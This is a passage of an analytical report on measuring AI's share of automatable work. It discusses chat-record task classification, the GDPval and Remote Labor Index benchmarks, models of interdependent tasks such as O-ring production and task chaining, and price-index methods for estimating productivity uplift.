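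Tasks with generic names therefore include chats from many occupations. More than 15% of the ChatGPT records fall under editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Many more people edit, but O\*NET includes their editing in tasks such as preparing a report or a legal brief. In the Claude data, designing computer systems or applications accounts for 16.7% of use, compared with 2% in the survey. The ten largest tasks make up 46% to 61% of use in the three sets of chat records, and 22% in the survey.

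Misclassified chats can distort occupational figures considerably. When lawyers' chats are classified as editing, an index counts them towards the editors' score and not the lawyers'. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupational measures built from chat records are probably inaccurate, including Massenkoff and McCrory's "observed exposure". Their evidence against that measure is indirect, however. The Claude data they examined date from March 2025, and they compared shares of use, while observed exposure mainly depends on whether a task passes a threshold, so a misclassified chat matters less once a task has thousands of others.

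Grouping the tasks more broadly removes some of the errors. With 37 types of activity instead of 332, the survey's correlation with both the Claude and the ChatGPT records rises to 0.54, but with the Copilot records it reaches only 0.21. An analyst who has only chat records should report broad activities, such as writing or analyzing data, and avoid ranking occupations.

Workers in the survey may not notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound. The survey asked only whether people regularly use AI for a task, so someone who saves five minutes a week counts as much as someone who has AI do the whole task. Since every activity came from O\*NET, the survey is no better than the chat records for detecting new work.

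## Scoring AI on samples of paid work

The most direct way to score a task is to give it to an AI system and compare the result with a professional's. Two groups of researchers have done this with samples of a few hundred pieces of work. OpenAI's GDPval samples computer work from occupations with high total pay. The Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, samples completed freelance projects. Each produces a percentage, but neither percentage is the share of the whole economy's work that AI can automate, because neither sample represents all of that work. Both percentages also get harder to interpret as AI changes what people pay for.

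### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

To decide which occupations were digital, they had the OpenAI model GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as either manual/physical or digital/knowledge work. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were labeled digital/knowledge work. Counter and rental clerks only just qualified, at 64%. Registered nurses scored 81%, which seems high for a job done largely at the bedside. This is probably because a task such as assessing a patient is neither manual nor digital, but had to be given one of the two labels.

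Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote test tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation. Each of these takes a professional about seven hours on average.

Other experts in the same occupation grade the results. They see the request and a set of unlabeled deliverables, some by people and some by AI, and rank them. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the AI's deliverable as good as or better than the human one. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the first seven models, with 47.6%. The original paper described this as just over half of the tasks, which Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected to just under half. Current models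 would probably score well above that 2025 result. Anthropic's table of results for its newest model, from November 2026, doesn't include GDPval.

A win rate doesn't measure the fraction of tasks AI can do. If an AI system's work were exactly as good as the experts' and graders never declared a tie, it would win 50% of comparisons even though it could do every task. A system that beat the experts on half the tasks and failed on the other half would also win 50%.

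GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, was closer to the first case. Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts review a sample of the comparisons it had lost. The experts judged about 29% of GPT-5's deliverables in this sample bad or catastrophic, about 48% acceptable but weaker than the human version, and 23% better than the human version. If all its winning deliverables were also usable, professionals could have used roughly 80% of GPT-5's work, about twice its win rate.

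Somebody still has to check the work, however. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a professional needs if she tries the AI once and does the task herself whenever the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the AI's working time, R the time to review its work, w the win rate and H the time the professional would take alone. For GPT-5 the formula gives about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That is 11% less than the 404 minutes the task takes without AI, well below the 50% saving that the usual exposure test requires. With the same review time, a model would need a win rate of about 78% to pass that test. The formula probably understates the saving, because it assumes that the professional starts again after every loss. Many of the losing deliverables needed only improvement.

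### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected most of the projects for *Remote Labor Index* by posting jobs on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and buying samples of past work for an average of $41 each. They recruited 358 freelancers and gathered 550 projects, then removed those that were incomplete or unsuitable, leaving 240. These fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and include an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, a browser game and a redesigned bathroom. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work.

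The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. Together, the projects were worth $143,991, based mostly on what the freelancers said they had earned.

A project counts as automated if the AI's deliverable meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each deliverable and the majority decides. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost everything failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They reviewed every success and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 projects.

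The best agent in October 2025, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those two scores differ by about one project in 240.

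Fable 5's score was originally 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The original and later scores are consistent with 35 successes out of 218 projects and 38 out of 240, so a small change in the sample was enough to change the score.

Better models account for only part of the early rise. In 2025 each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. By the time it tested Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. It had also added a second AI agent to criticize the work and send it back for revision, which improved the results. Running one of the 2025 models with the new setup would show how much of the increase came from the extra resources.

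The automation rate also ignores what the AI costs. An agent that spends $150 on a project is more expensive than a freelancer who charges $100. Mazeika and colleagues therefore publish a second measure, "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(hᵢ, cᵢ) / Σ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the freelancer's price for project i and cᵢ is the cost of the cheapest AI system that completes it. If no system can complete it, the formula uses the freelancer's price. Suppose AI can complete one of two $200 projects for $150. The automation rate is 50%, but autoflation is 12.5%.

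### Why neither score is a share of the economy's work

Both benchmarks leave out physical work and most work that depends on talking to people. GDPval has no tasks that require communication between individuals, confidential personal data or a company's own software. Its 220 graded tasks touch on 14% of the O\*NET tasks for its 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index has no tutoring, customer service or project management, and no work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking.

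The tasks in both samples also come with clear instructions, whereas people at work often have to find out what the problem is before they can solve it. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2, which completed two-fifths of a set of freelance projects.

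Even within the work they cover, the benchmarks don't weight tasks by economic value. GDPval grades five tasks per occupation, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. In the Remote Labor Index, a $50 logo counts as much as a $10,000 animation. Manus's score of 2.5% corresponds to six projects worth $1,720 in total, so weighting projects by value would have lowered it to 1.2%.

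At least one of these omissions makes AI look worse than it is, rather than better. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do many such projects, so including them would reveal little about the differences between models. That makes sense for comparing models, but it means the score understates how much freelance work AI can do. If writing had made up a tenth of the sample and AI could do 60% of it, the best score in October 2025 would have been about 8% (0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 60%) instead of 2.5%.

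### What happens when the market changes

A benchmark that keeps the same projects is a small fixed basket, and it goes out of date as other fixed baskets do. As clients start making their own logos and advertisements with AI, more of the sample will be work that nobody pays a freelancer to do.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that an old sample might remain informative because AI that can do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. A calculator, by contrast, could not do the next jobs of the people it replaced. This resembles Davidson's argument that new tasks are made of old ones, and it applies best to a score near 100%. AI that scores 41% still fails at most of the projects, and the new work may mostly resemble the projects it fails.

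Drawing a new sample every year keeps the work current but creates a selection effect. Suppose clients post 100 projects on a freelance site and an AI system can do 20 of them, so it scores 20%. Over the next year, clients learn to do those 20 with AI themselves and post only the other 80. A better AI system then comes out that can do 30 of the original 100, including the same 20. Researchers who sample the site again will find that the new system can do 10 of the 80 projects, a score of 12.5%, even though it can do 10 more of the original projects than the old system could.

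If a is the share of the original projects that the new system can do, and q is the share that clients have withdrawn because AI can do them, then

new score = (a − q) / (1 − q)

With q at 20%, the new system would have to do 36 of the original 100 projects to match the old score of 20%. If clients had withdrawn only half of the 20 projects, the score would have risen slightly, to 22%. The score on a resampled benchmark therefore depends on how quickly clients adopt AI as well as on how capable the AI is.

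Clients may instead order more work if freelancers who use AI cut their prices. If clients had doubled their orders for the 20 easy projects instead of withdrawing them, the new system could do 50 of 120 projects and would score 42%, compared with 30% on the original sample.

A new sample also changes the standard AI has to meet, because freelancers may well have used AI to produce the recent work they sell. The benchmark would then compare AI working alone with a person working with AI, and AI's score could fall because the human work had improved. Researchers should record which tools each freelancer used, or ask some of them to do the work without AI.

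### Anchor sets and dated samples

The best way to correct for the selection effect is to keep the old projects as an anchor set, add a dated set of new projects, and run every model on both. In the example, the four scores would be as follows.

| | Original 100 projects | New sample of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Old AI system | 20% | 0% |
| New AI system | 30% | 12.5% |

Both columns show that AI has improved. The old system scores zero on the new sample because clients have withdrawn everything it could do. An analyst can also split the misleading 7.5-point fall into a 10-point gain from better AI and a 17.5-point loss from the change of sample. With more sets, she can join the successive comparisons into a linked share.

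Using only the anchor set is cheaper and may be enough for a few years. But AI developers may train on the projects if they leak, so Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 private. The set also stops being useful once models can do nearly everything in it. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that GDPval can avoid this ceiling by comparing new models with stronger models instead of with people. That would still rank the models, but the score would no longer show how AI compares with a professional.

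Using only new samples adds random error to comparisons, on top of the selection effect. If the 240 projects were a random sample, a score of 41.3% would have a 95% margin of error of about six points either way. Two independent samples of that size could differ by nine points by chance. Comparing two models on the same projects removes much of this error, because both scores then reflect the same mix of easy and hard work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, so readers have to work out the margin themselves.

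Running every model on both sets doubles the grading, which already takes many hours. At an average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation, three evaluators need about 137 hours in total to grade one model on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval has 220 tasks with nine comparisons each, and each comparison takes over an hour, so grading one model takes at least 1,980 hours.

Using an AI system to grade the work could show progress that isn't real. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, which had passed 3.3% of the time. Among newer models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. One reason is that the judge can't operate professional software well enough to find hidden faults. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image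 generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so researchers could use it to decide which ones are worth grading by hand.

Old models, like old raters, also have to remain available. Saved deliverables are enough for the anchor set, but only a working copy of an old model can attempt new projects, so every round should include at least one open-weight model.

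Even the full grid of scores doesn't show how much work has left the market, so researchers should also record how many projects clients post in each category and what they pay. In the example, postings fall from 100 to 80. If clients now do all 20 missing projects with AI, adding them back gives (10 + 20) / (80 + 20), or 30%, the same as the anchor score. If postings hold steady while prices fall, freelancers may be using AI to work faster.

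Mazeika and colleagues recorded prices for 95% of their projects and working hours for 84%, but not how often clients commission similar work. They also don't have completion dates for all the projects, so their total of $143,991 mixes prices from different years. Records of volume could show a decline but not its cause, because clients may have hired staff or cut their budgets instead of turning to AI. To find the cause, researchers would have to ask the clients who stopped posting.

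## Allowing for tasks that depend on one another

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index judge whole projects, so a freelance animation with good pictures and a broken soundtrack fails. An automatable share instead adds up the scores of separate tasks, so AI gets credit for the pictures even if no client would buy the film. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains that the usual method assumes automating one task has no effect on how productively people do the others, an assumption that is wrong for most jobs.

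Suppose every project in a sample consists of ten tasks, and AI succeeds at each task in 90% of the projects. The additive share is 90%, but the share of projects that AI can finish alone can be anywhere from zero to 90%. If its failures are all in the same 10% of projects, it can finish the other 90%. If every project contains exactly one failure, it can finish none. If the failures are independent, it can finish 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

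Tasks can depend on one another through the quality of the product, the order of the work or the skills of the person doing it. Economists have modeled each of these.

### Quality that multiplies

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of production named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Because one bad step can ruin the product, the model multiplies the qualities of the steps instead of adding them. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which Autor applied the idea to automation: when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb added the worker's time to the model.

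In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among her tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time she gives it. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality. If it does, she puts the freed hours into her remaining tasks. The table shows a job with two tasks. The quality of her work on each task equals the fraction of the day she spends on it, and the machine's quality is 0.3.

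| Who does the work | Quality of A | Quality of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker does both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The machine does A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| The machine does both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The machine is worse at A than the worker, but handing A over raises output by 20% because she can spend her whole day on B. A rater who asks whether AI can do A at equal quality would score it at zero, although the firm gains from automating it if the machine is cheap enough. Handing over B as well cuts output by 70%, even though the machine is equally good at both tasks. An additive index would give them the same score.

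The machine can be worse than the worker only up to a point. If she does n tasks at quality q and the firm automates k of them, output rises when the machine's quality exceeds

q × ((n − k) / n)^((n − k) / k)

If a job has two tasks and the machine takes over one, it has to be half as good at that task as the worker was. If the job has ten tasks, the machine has to be 39% as good as the worker to take over one of them, and 77% as good to take over nine.

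Gans and Goldfarb conclude that additive indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. If an analyst counts A as automated, the automated share in the example is 50%, but the worker still works a full day. Even if customers want no more output than before, the firm needs 0.25 / 0.30, or 83%, of its workers, so it cuts 17% of them, not half. If better or cheaper output attracts enough customers, the firm may hire more workers.

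The result depends heavily on the assumption that extra time improves the remaining work. If more time on B didn't improve its quality, automating A would lower output to 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the machine would have to be 71% as good as the worker instead of 50%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take greater care over strategy. That seems plausible, but a cashier with twice as long for each customer probably wouldn't do the job much better. Gans recommends pairing exposure scores with records of how people spend their time before and after adoption, and measures of how well they do their remaining tasks.

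The number of tasks in a job also affects what firms choose to automate. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. If people do no other task in the job, the firm can stop paying wages for it, but if 19 others remain, the firm still needs the workers. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* therefore argues that truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, are at greater risk than management consultants, who have higher exposure scores. The reasoning is sound, but an analyst can't apply it by counting O\*NET tasks, because that count depends on how finely the database divides each job.

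### Steps that AI does in succession

Somebody usually has to check AI's work, and the number of checks depends on the order of the tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. When AI does several steps in a row (a "chain"), each result goes straight into the next step and the person checks only the last one. For example, a data scientist might define the question herself, have AI find the data, analyze it and draft a report, then check and present the report.

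A longer chain saves checks but is more likely to fail, and after a failure the person has to start the whole chain again. If step i succeeds with probability qᵢ, and requesting and checking one attempt takes t minutes, a chain of n steps takes on average

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a job of ten steps, half of them easy for AI and half hard. Each step takes 5 minutes by hand, so the whole job takes 50 minutes without AI. Each AI attempt at a step takes 1 minute to request and check. AI always succeeds at an easy step but only a tenth of the time at a hard one. A hard step would therefore take 10 minutes on average with AI, so the person does it by hand.

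| Order of the steps | Checking the easy steps | Doing the hard steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard steps alternate | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| All the easy steps come first | 1 minute | 25 minutes | 26 minutes |

The additive share is 50% in both cases, although AI saves 20 minutes in one and 24 in the other.

AI may also take over a step that a person does faster. Suppose a step takes 1.5 minutes by hand, and AI succeeds at it half the time, with each attempt taking 1 minute to check. On its own, the step would take an average of 2 minutes with AI, so the person should do it. But if it falls between two easy steps that AI does, doing it by hand means checking those two separately, and the three steps take 1 + 1.5 + 1, or 3.5 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain and the person checks only the final result, they take an average of 1 / 0.5, or 2 minutes. An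 analyst who compares AI with people one step at a time would wrongly expect the middle step to stay with people.

Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index to capture the effect of order. In a hypothetical pass through the job, AI succeeds or fails at each step according to its probability. Each failed step counts as the time it takes by hand or with repeated AI attempts, whichever is shorter. Each unbroken run of successes counts as the time for one check, or the time to do those steps by hand if that is shorter. The index is the average total over all possible outcomes. In the ten-step job, it is about 27 when easy and hard steps alternate and about 24 when the easy ones come first.

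If every check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least that long by hand, the index is always between 0.25 and 1.25 times the shortest time a person with AI would need to do the job. Because this range is wide, the index is more useful for separating very different jobs than for ranking similar ones.

Testing the model required the order in which people do their tasks, which O\*NET doesn't record. Demirer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to put the tasks of each of 872 occupations in a plausible order. They measured exposure with the human ratings of 2023, counting only tasks that a chatbot could speed up on its own, and measured AI use with Anthropic's records. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, people did a substantially smaller share of tasks with AI when the exposed tasks were more scattered. People were also more likely to use AI for a given kind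 of task in occupations where they used it for the neighboring tasks.

This evidence supports the model but doesn't establish that AI tasks cluster because clustering saves checks, and Demirer and colleagues don't claim that the relationships are causal. GPT-5-mini may have placed similar tasks side by side, and AI tends to be good or bad at similar tasks together, which would produce clusters anyway. The runs of AI tasks averaged only 1.45 tasks, which is longer than in random reorderings, but most runs were probably a single task, with no check to save. Demirer and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated the analysis with ten other prompts. The orderings agreed only partly, with an average rank correlation of 0.6, which means that two prompts put about 80% of pairs of tasks in the same order.

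The model also shows how costs can fall suddenly while AI improves smoothly. In one example, a job has a short step that needs a skilled worker and is hard for AI, followed by a long, easy one. As AI's success rate at the easy step rises from 25% to 77%, the firm uses AI only for that step, and its costs fall gradually from 18 to about 12.5. Above 77%, the firm saves money by having AI do both steps in a chain under one low-skilled worker, and costs drop steeply toward 2. At the switch, AI still fails at the hard step about four times in five, so a task rating for that step would probably be zero even though the firm has stopped hiring people to do it. However, the example assumes that a worker without the skill for the hard step can tell whether AI got it right, which is doubtful in work such as law or medicine.

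### The skills of the people who remain

Losing a task to a machine can help one worker and hurt another in the same job. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model an occupation as a bundle of tasks that everyone in it has to do. Each worker has a fixed level of skill at each task. When a machine takes over a task, workers divide the freed time among the remaining tasks in proportion to the time they already spent on each, as the invented clerk did when software took over her keying.

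A worker's wage depends on her skills, weighted by the time she spends using them. The change in the logarithm of her wage is

change common to the occupation + w × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

where w is the automated task's share of her time, and the average uses the new time shares. Freund and Mann apply this reasoning to lawyers. Suppose two lawyers each spend 20% of their time processing documents. One has a skill of 1 at documents and 0 at everything else, and the other has 0 at documents and 0.25 at everything else. They earn the same, because 0.2 × 1 and 0.8 × 0.25 both equal 0.2. When software takes over the documents, the document specialist's wage falls by 18% and her colleague's rises by 5%, before any change common to all lawyers. An exposure index gives both of them 20%.

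To estimate real effects, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O\*NET task statements into 38 kinds of task and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on them. They inferred workers' skills from wages and job changes in a long-running survey of Americans. Only 2% of occupations spend more than half their time on one kind of task, so the mix of remaining tasks matters in almost every occupation.

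Their 2025 version simulates the complete automation of processing and analyzing records. Average wages rise in the most exposed occupations, partly because workers with other strengths move in, but the people who already worked there lose on average. An analyst who tested an exposure index against average pay by occupation could therefore wrongly conclude that exposure had helped those original workers.

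In the 2026 version, Freund and Mann also allow prices to adjust. Moderate exposure then raises wages on average and high exposure lowers them, though the effects vary widely within occupations. They describe exposure measures as "useful but not sufficient statistics".

These are all projections from a model with some strong assumptions. In the 2025 version, only 18% of workers stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the survey, so the model probably exaggerates how easily people move to work that suits them. It also leaves out the possibility that workers get better at the remaining tasks, as a lawyer who now spends more time with clients might well do. The broader point seems safer, because *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) also finds that the effect of automation on inequality depends on how strongly skill at one task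 correlates with skill at others.

Autor and Thompson consider whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. Expert tasks involve solving problems and making decisions that require specialized training and knowledge. In their model, workers can do tasks that need less expertise than they have, but not tasks that need more. Removing the inexpert tasks can therefore raise pay while employment falls, as with accounting clerks, and removing the expert tasks can lower pay while employment rises, as with inventory clerks. Pay could move in opposite directions in two occupations that each have an automatable share of 40%.

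An analyst can allow for this by labeling the tasks within each occupation as expert or inexpert and reporting the exposed share of each separately. The labels have to be set for each occupation because the same activity can be expert work in one job and inexpert in another. They still won't show what will happen to each worker. If document work is the inexpert part of a lawyer's job, automating it may raise lawyers' average pay, but the document specialist can still end up worse off.

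Employers may also regroup tasks into different jobs. If AI reads a hospital's scans, the hospital can have its radiologists both oversee the AI system and advise other doctors, or it can hire a specialist to oversee the system. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that an estimate of how exposure affects wages can get even the direction of the effect wrong if it assumes each job's mix of tasks stays the same. The size and direction of the error depend on how employers regroup the tasks, so exposure scores alone can't correct it.

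### What to report alongside the share

The table compares three invented occupations using the times from the ten-step example, but with six steps in each job. Without AI, a job takes 30 minutes.

| Occupation | Additive share | Longest run of steps AI can do | Jobs AI can do end to end | Average time people still spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard steps alternate in every job | 50% | 1 | 0% | 18 minutes |
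| The three easy steps are together in every job | 50% | 3 | 0% | 16 minutes |
| Half the jobs are all easy, half all hard | 50% | 6 | 50% | 15.5 minutes |

The average time differs little, but in the bottom row half the workers have one minute of checking left out of 30 minutes of work, and the other half still do all their work. Reporting the distribution of exposure would show this.

An analyst can publish the share of an occupation's working time at each score without collecting new data. If half the time goes to tasks that score 1 and half to tasks that score 0, the average is the same as if every task scored ½, but people can hand over whole tasks only in the first case. Differences between jobs in the same occupation are harder to measure, because O\*NET describes the occupation as a whole. These differences can be large. Workers in Bick and colleagues' survey did fewer than half of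 the ten main activities listed for their occupation. With answers from individual workers, an analyst could calculate a share for each person and report the spread.

To measure adjacency, a researcher needs to know the order of the tasks and who passes work to whom. Workers can supply this in the same survey. If she uses orderings generated by a language model, she should try several prompts and publish the range of results. She should also leave out occupations whose tasks don't form a sequence, such as receptionists, whose calls and visitors arrive in no fixed order.

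The share of jobs that AI can do end to end is the most relevant of these figures to full replacement, but it is sensitive to the task list. One minor task that AI can't do excludes a job, even if the employer could drop that task or give it to somebody else. The analyst should count only essential tasks and publish the list. Scoring whole projects, as the Remote Labor Index does, avoids this problem but covers far less work.

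Publishing these figures separately lets readers see which results come from the scores and which from a theory of production. Merging them into one corrected share would require the analyst to specify how tasks combine in each of some 900 occupations, which nobody has measured, and the result would change whenever she revised those assumptions.

Defenders of additive shares can reply that hours add up. If people spend 40% of their working time on tasks that AI can do, that is a fact about AI's capabilities however the tasks combine, and measuring it requires no model of production. Gans, whose work with Goldfarb is among the main criticisms of these indices, still considers exposure measures the right place to start because they show where to look.

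The reply is less convincing for shares close to 100%. Raters usually judge each task as if AI started with correct information and a person checked the result. In a chain of tasks, AI starts each later step with its own earlier output, including any mistakes. AI could therefore score 1 on every task in a job and still be unable to do the job without a person checking its work between steps.

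## Updating the basket as tasks appear, shrink and vanish

An analyst who publishes an automatable share every year has to revise the basket as people's work changes, and each revision alone can change the share. Statistical offices have a similar problem with consumer prices. Households buy more of whatever becomes cheaper, so the basket behind a price index goes out of date, much as a task list does when AI makes some tasks quicker. The offices' formulas apply directly to the productivity gains from AI, but only partly to the share of work AI can do, because that share isn't a comparison of costs.

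### Old baskets and new baskets

A price index compares what a basket costs at two dates. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, credit the English economist Lowe with setting out the method in detail in 1823. He proposed pricing a fixed list of common goods each year and drawing up a new list every five years. Later economists asked which year's purchases the list should contain. In the table, p is a price, q a quantity and s an item's share of spending, with 0 for the earlier date and 1 for the later one.

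| Index | Formula | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σ p₁q₀ / Σ p₀q₀ | What people bought at the start |
| Paasche | Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₀q₁ | What people bought at the end |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | Both |
| Törnqvist | Π (p₁/p₀)^((s₀ + s₁)/2) | Average of the two sets of spending shares |

The Laspeyres index overstates the rise in the cost of living because it doesn't account for people's shift toward items that became relatively cheap. The Paasche index understates the rise because it uses the basket people chose after prices changed, even when calculating the cost at the old prices. The two baskets are equally justified, so Diewert and Shimizu recommend averaging the two indices. The Fisher and Törnqvist indices usually give nearly the same result, but Diewert (2023), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, warns that they can differ significantly when prices swing widely or some are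 missing.

The choice of base year matters most when one item's price collapses. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) calculated US output growth in 1998 using the prices of different years. Growth was 4.5% with 1995 prices, 6.5% with 1990 prices, 18.8% with 1980 prices and 37.4% with 1970 prices. Computing power was so expensive in 1970 that, at that year's prices, the extra computers of 1998 outweighed everything else. Whelan notes that those computers would have been enormously valuable a few years earlier, but the increase would never have happened if prices hadn't fallen. Since 1996, the US Commerce Department has avoided the problem by chaining. It calculates each year's growth from the prices of that year and the year before, then multiplies the yearly figures together.

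### Three measures of uplift

For someone dividing up her working day, the price of a task is the time it takes. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used this idea to separate three meanings of "uplift", the factor by which AI raises productivity:

- Uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀
- Uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁
- Uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

Here t₀ and t₁ are the hours each task takes without and with AI, x₀ and x₁ are how many of each task she does before and after AI arrives, and u is the value of the whole day's work. "New tasks" means everything she does once AI is available, including tasks she has always done. Uplift on old tasks is 1 divided by a Laspeyres index of time costs, and uplift on new tasks is 1 divided by a Paasche index. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, adapt a classic result about price indices to show that

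uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

METR's example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day. Without AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. She still spends half her day on each activity, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

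Her old day's work took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, an uplift of 33% (8 / 6 = 1.33). Her new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 50% (12 / 8 = 1.5).

Her choices show why the gain in value lies between 33% and 50%. In eight hours with AI, she could do a third more of everything she did before, which would be worth a third more. If she chooses a different mix, she must value it at least as highly, so she gains at least 33%. Before AI, she could have done two-thirds of her new day's work in eight hours. She chose her old mix instead, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, and she gains at most 50%. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference.

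To get an exact figure, METR assumes that the value of her day is the square root of documents times pull requests. That value rises from √16 to √32, or by 41%. In METR's more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Uplift is then 67% measured on old tasks, 124% measured by value and 200% measured on new tasks.

In both cases the Fisher formula gives exactly the gain in value, since √(8/6 × 12/8) is √2, or 1.41. This exact match depends on the engineer's even split of her time, so an analyst who can't observe value can't count on the Fisher average being right. Suppose instead that AI speeds up a task fivefold, and that the task takes a tenth of her day both before and after. Uplift is then 9% on old tasks and 40% on new ones. The Fisher average is 23%, but the correct figure in this case is the Törnqvist average, 17%. With speed-ups this large, publishing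 both the old-task and new-task figures is safer than publishing an average.

The result rests on two assumptions. One is that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. This fails for an engineer whose team has no use for a second weekly status report. The gain in value then depends on whether she measures it at her old level of output or her new one. Uplift on old tasks is still a lower bound on the gain measured at her old level, and uplift on new tasks is still an upper bound on the gain measured at her new level.

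The other assumption is that she knows how much AI helps with each task and divides her time to get the most value. People often misjudge this, and METR notes that the inequality could then reverse. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI helps most with documents, and spends six hours on them and two on pull requests. She writes six documents and four pull requests, which would have taken ten hours without AI. Uplift on new tasks is then 25%, below the 33% on old tasks. The inequality could also reverse if she practices on tasks where AI helps little today because she expects it to help more next year.

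### Tasks that people do only because they became cheap

The measures differ most on what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people would never have attempted without AI because they would have taken too long. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps once an AI coding tool could produce a working one from a single request. Each would have taken him months without AI, so his productivity rose enormously when measured on new tasks. But he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that he didn't value them much, and Cunningham and Whitfill describe the real gain as modest.

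*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares this to an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People spend almost nothing on gold today, so their old basket barely gets cheaper, which suggests almost no gain. If they later spend 1% of their income on gold, their new basket would have cost about twice their income at the old price (0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99), which suggests they are twice as rich. The true gain depends on how much gold they would have bought at each price between the old and the new, which neither basket shows.

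A survey by METR (2026) offers some evidence that this happens at work. METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed their speed and the value of what they produce. The median answer for speed was three times as fast, while the median answers to three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times as much. Workers who use AI to build an elaborate dashboard that their project hardly needs would give answers like these.

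The survey's estimates for speed and value are doubtful, however, because people in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the survey responded. The gap between the two estimates is more credible, because many errors would affect both. But it isn't conclusive, since two of the value questions should have produced about the same answer and didn't.

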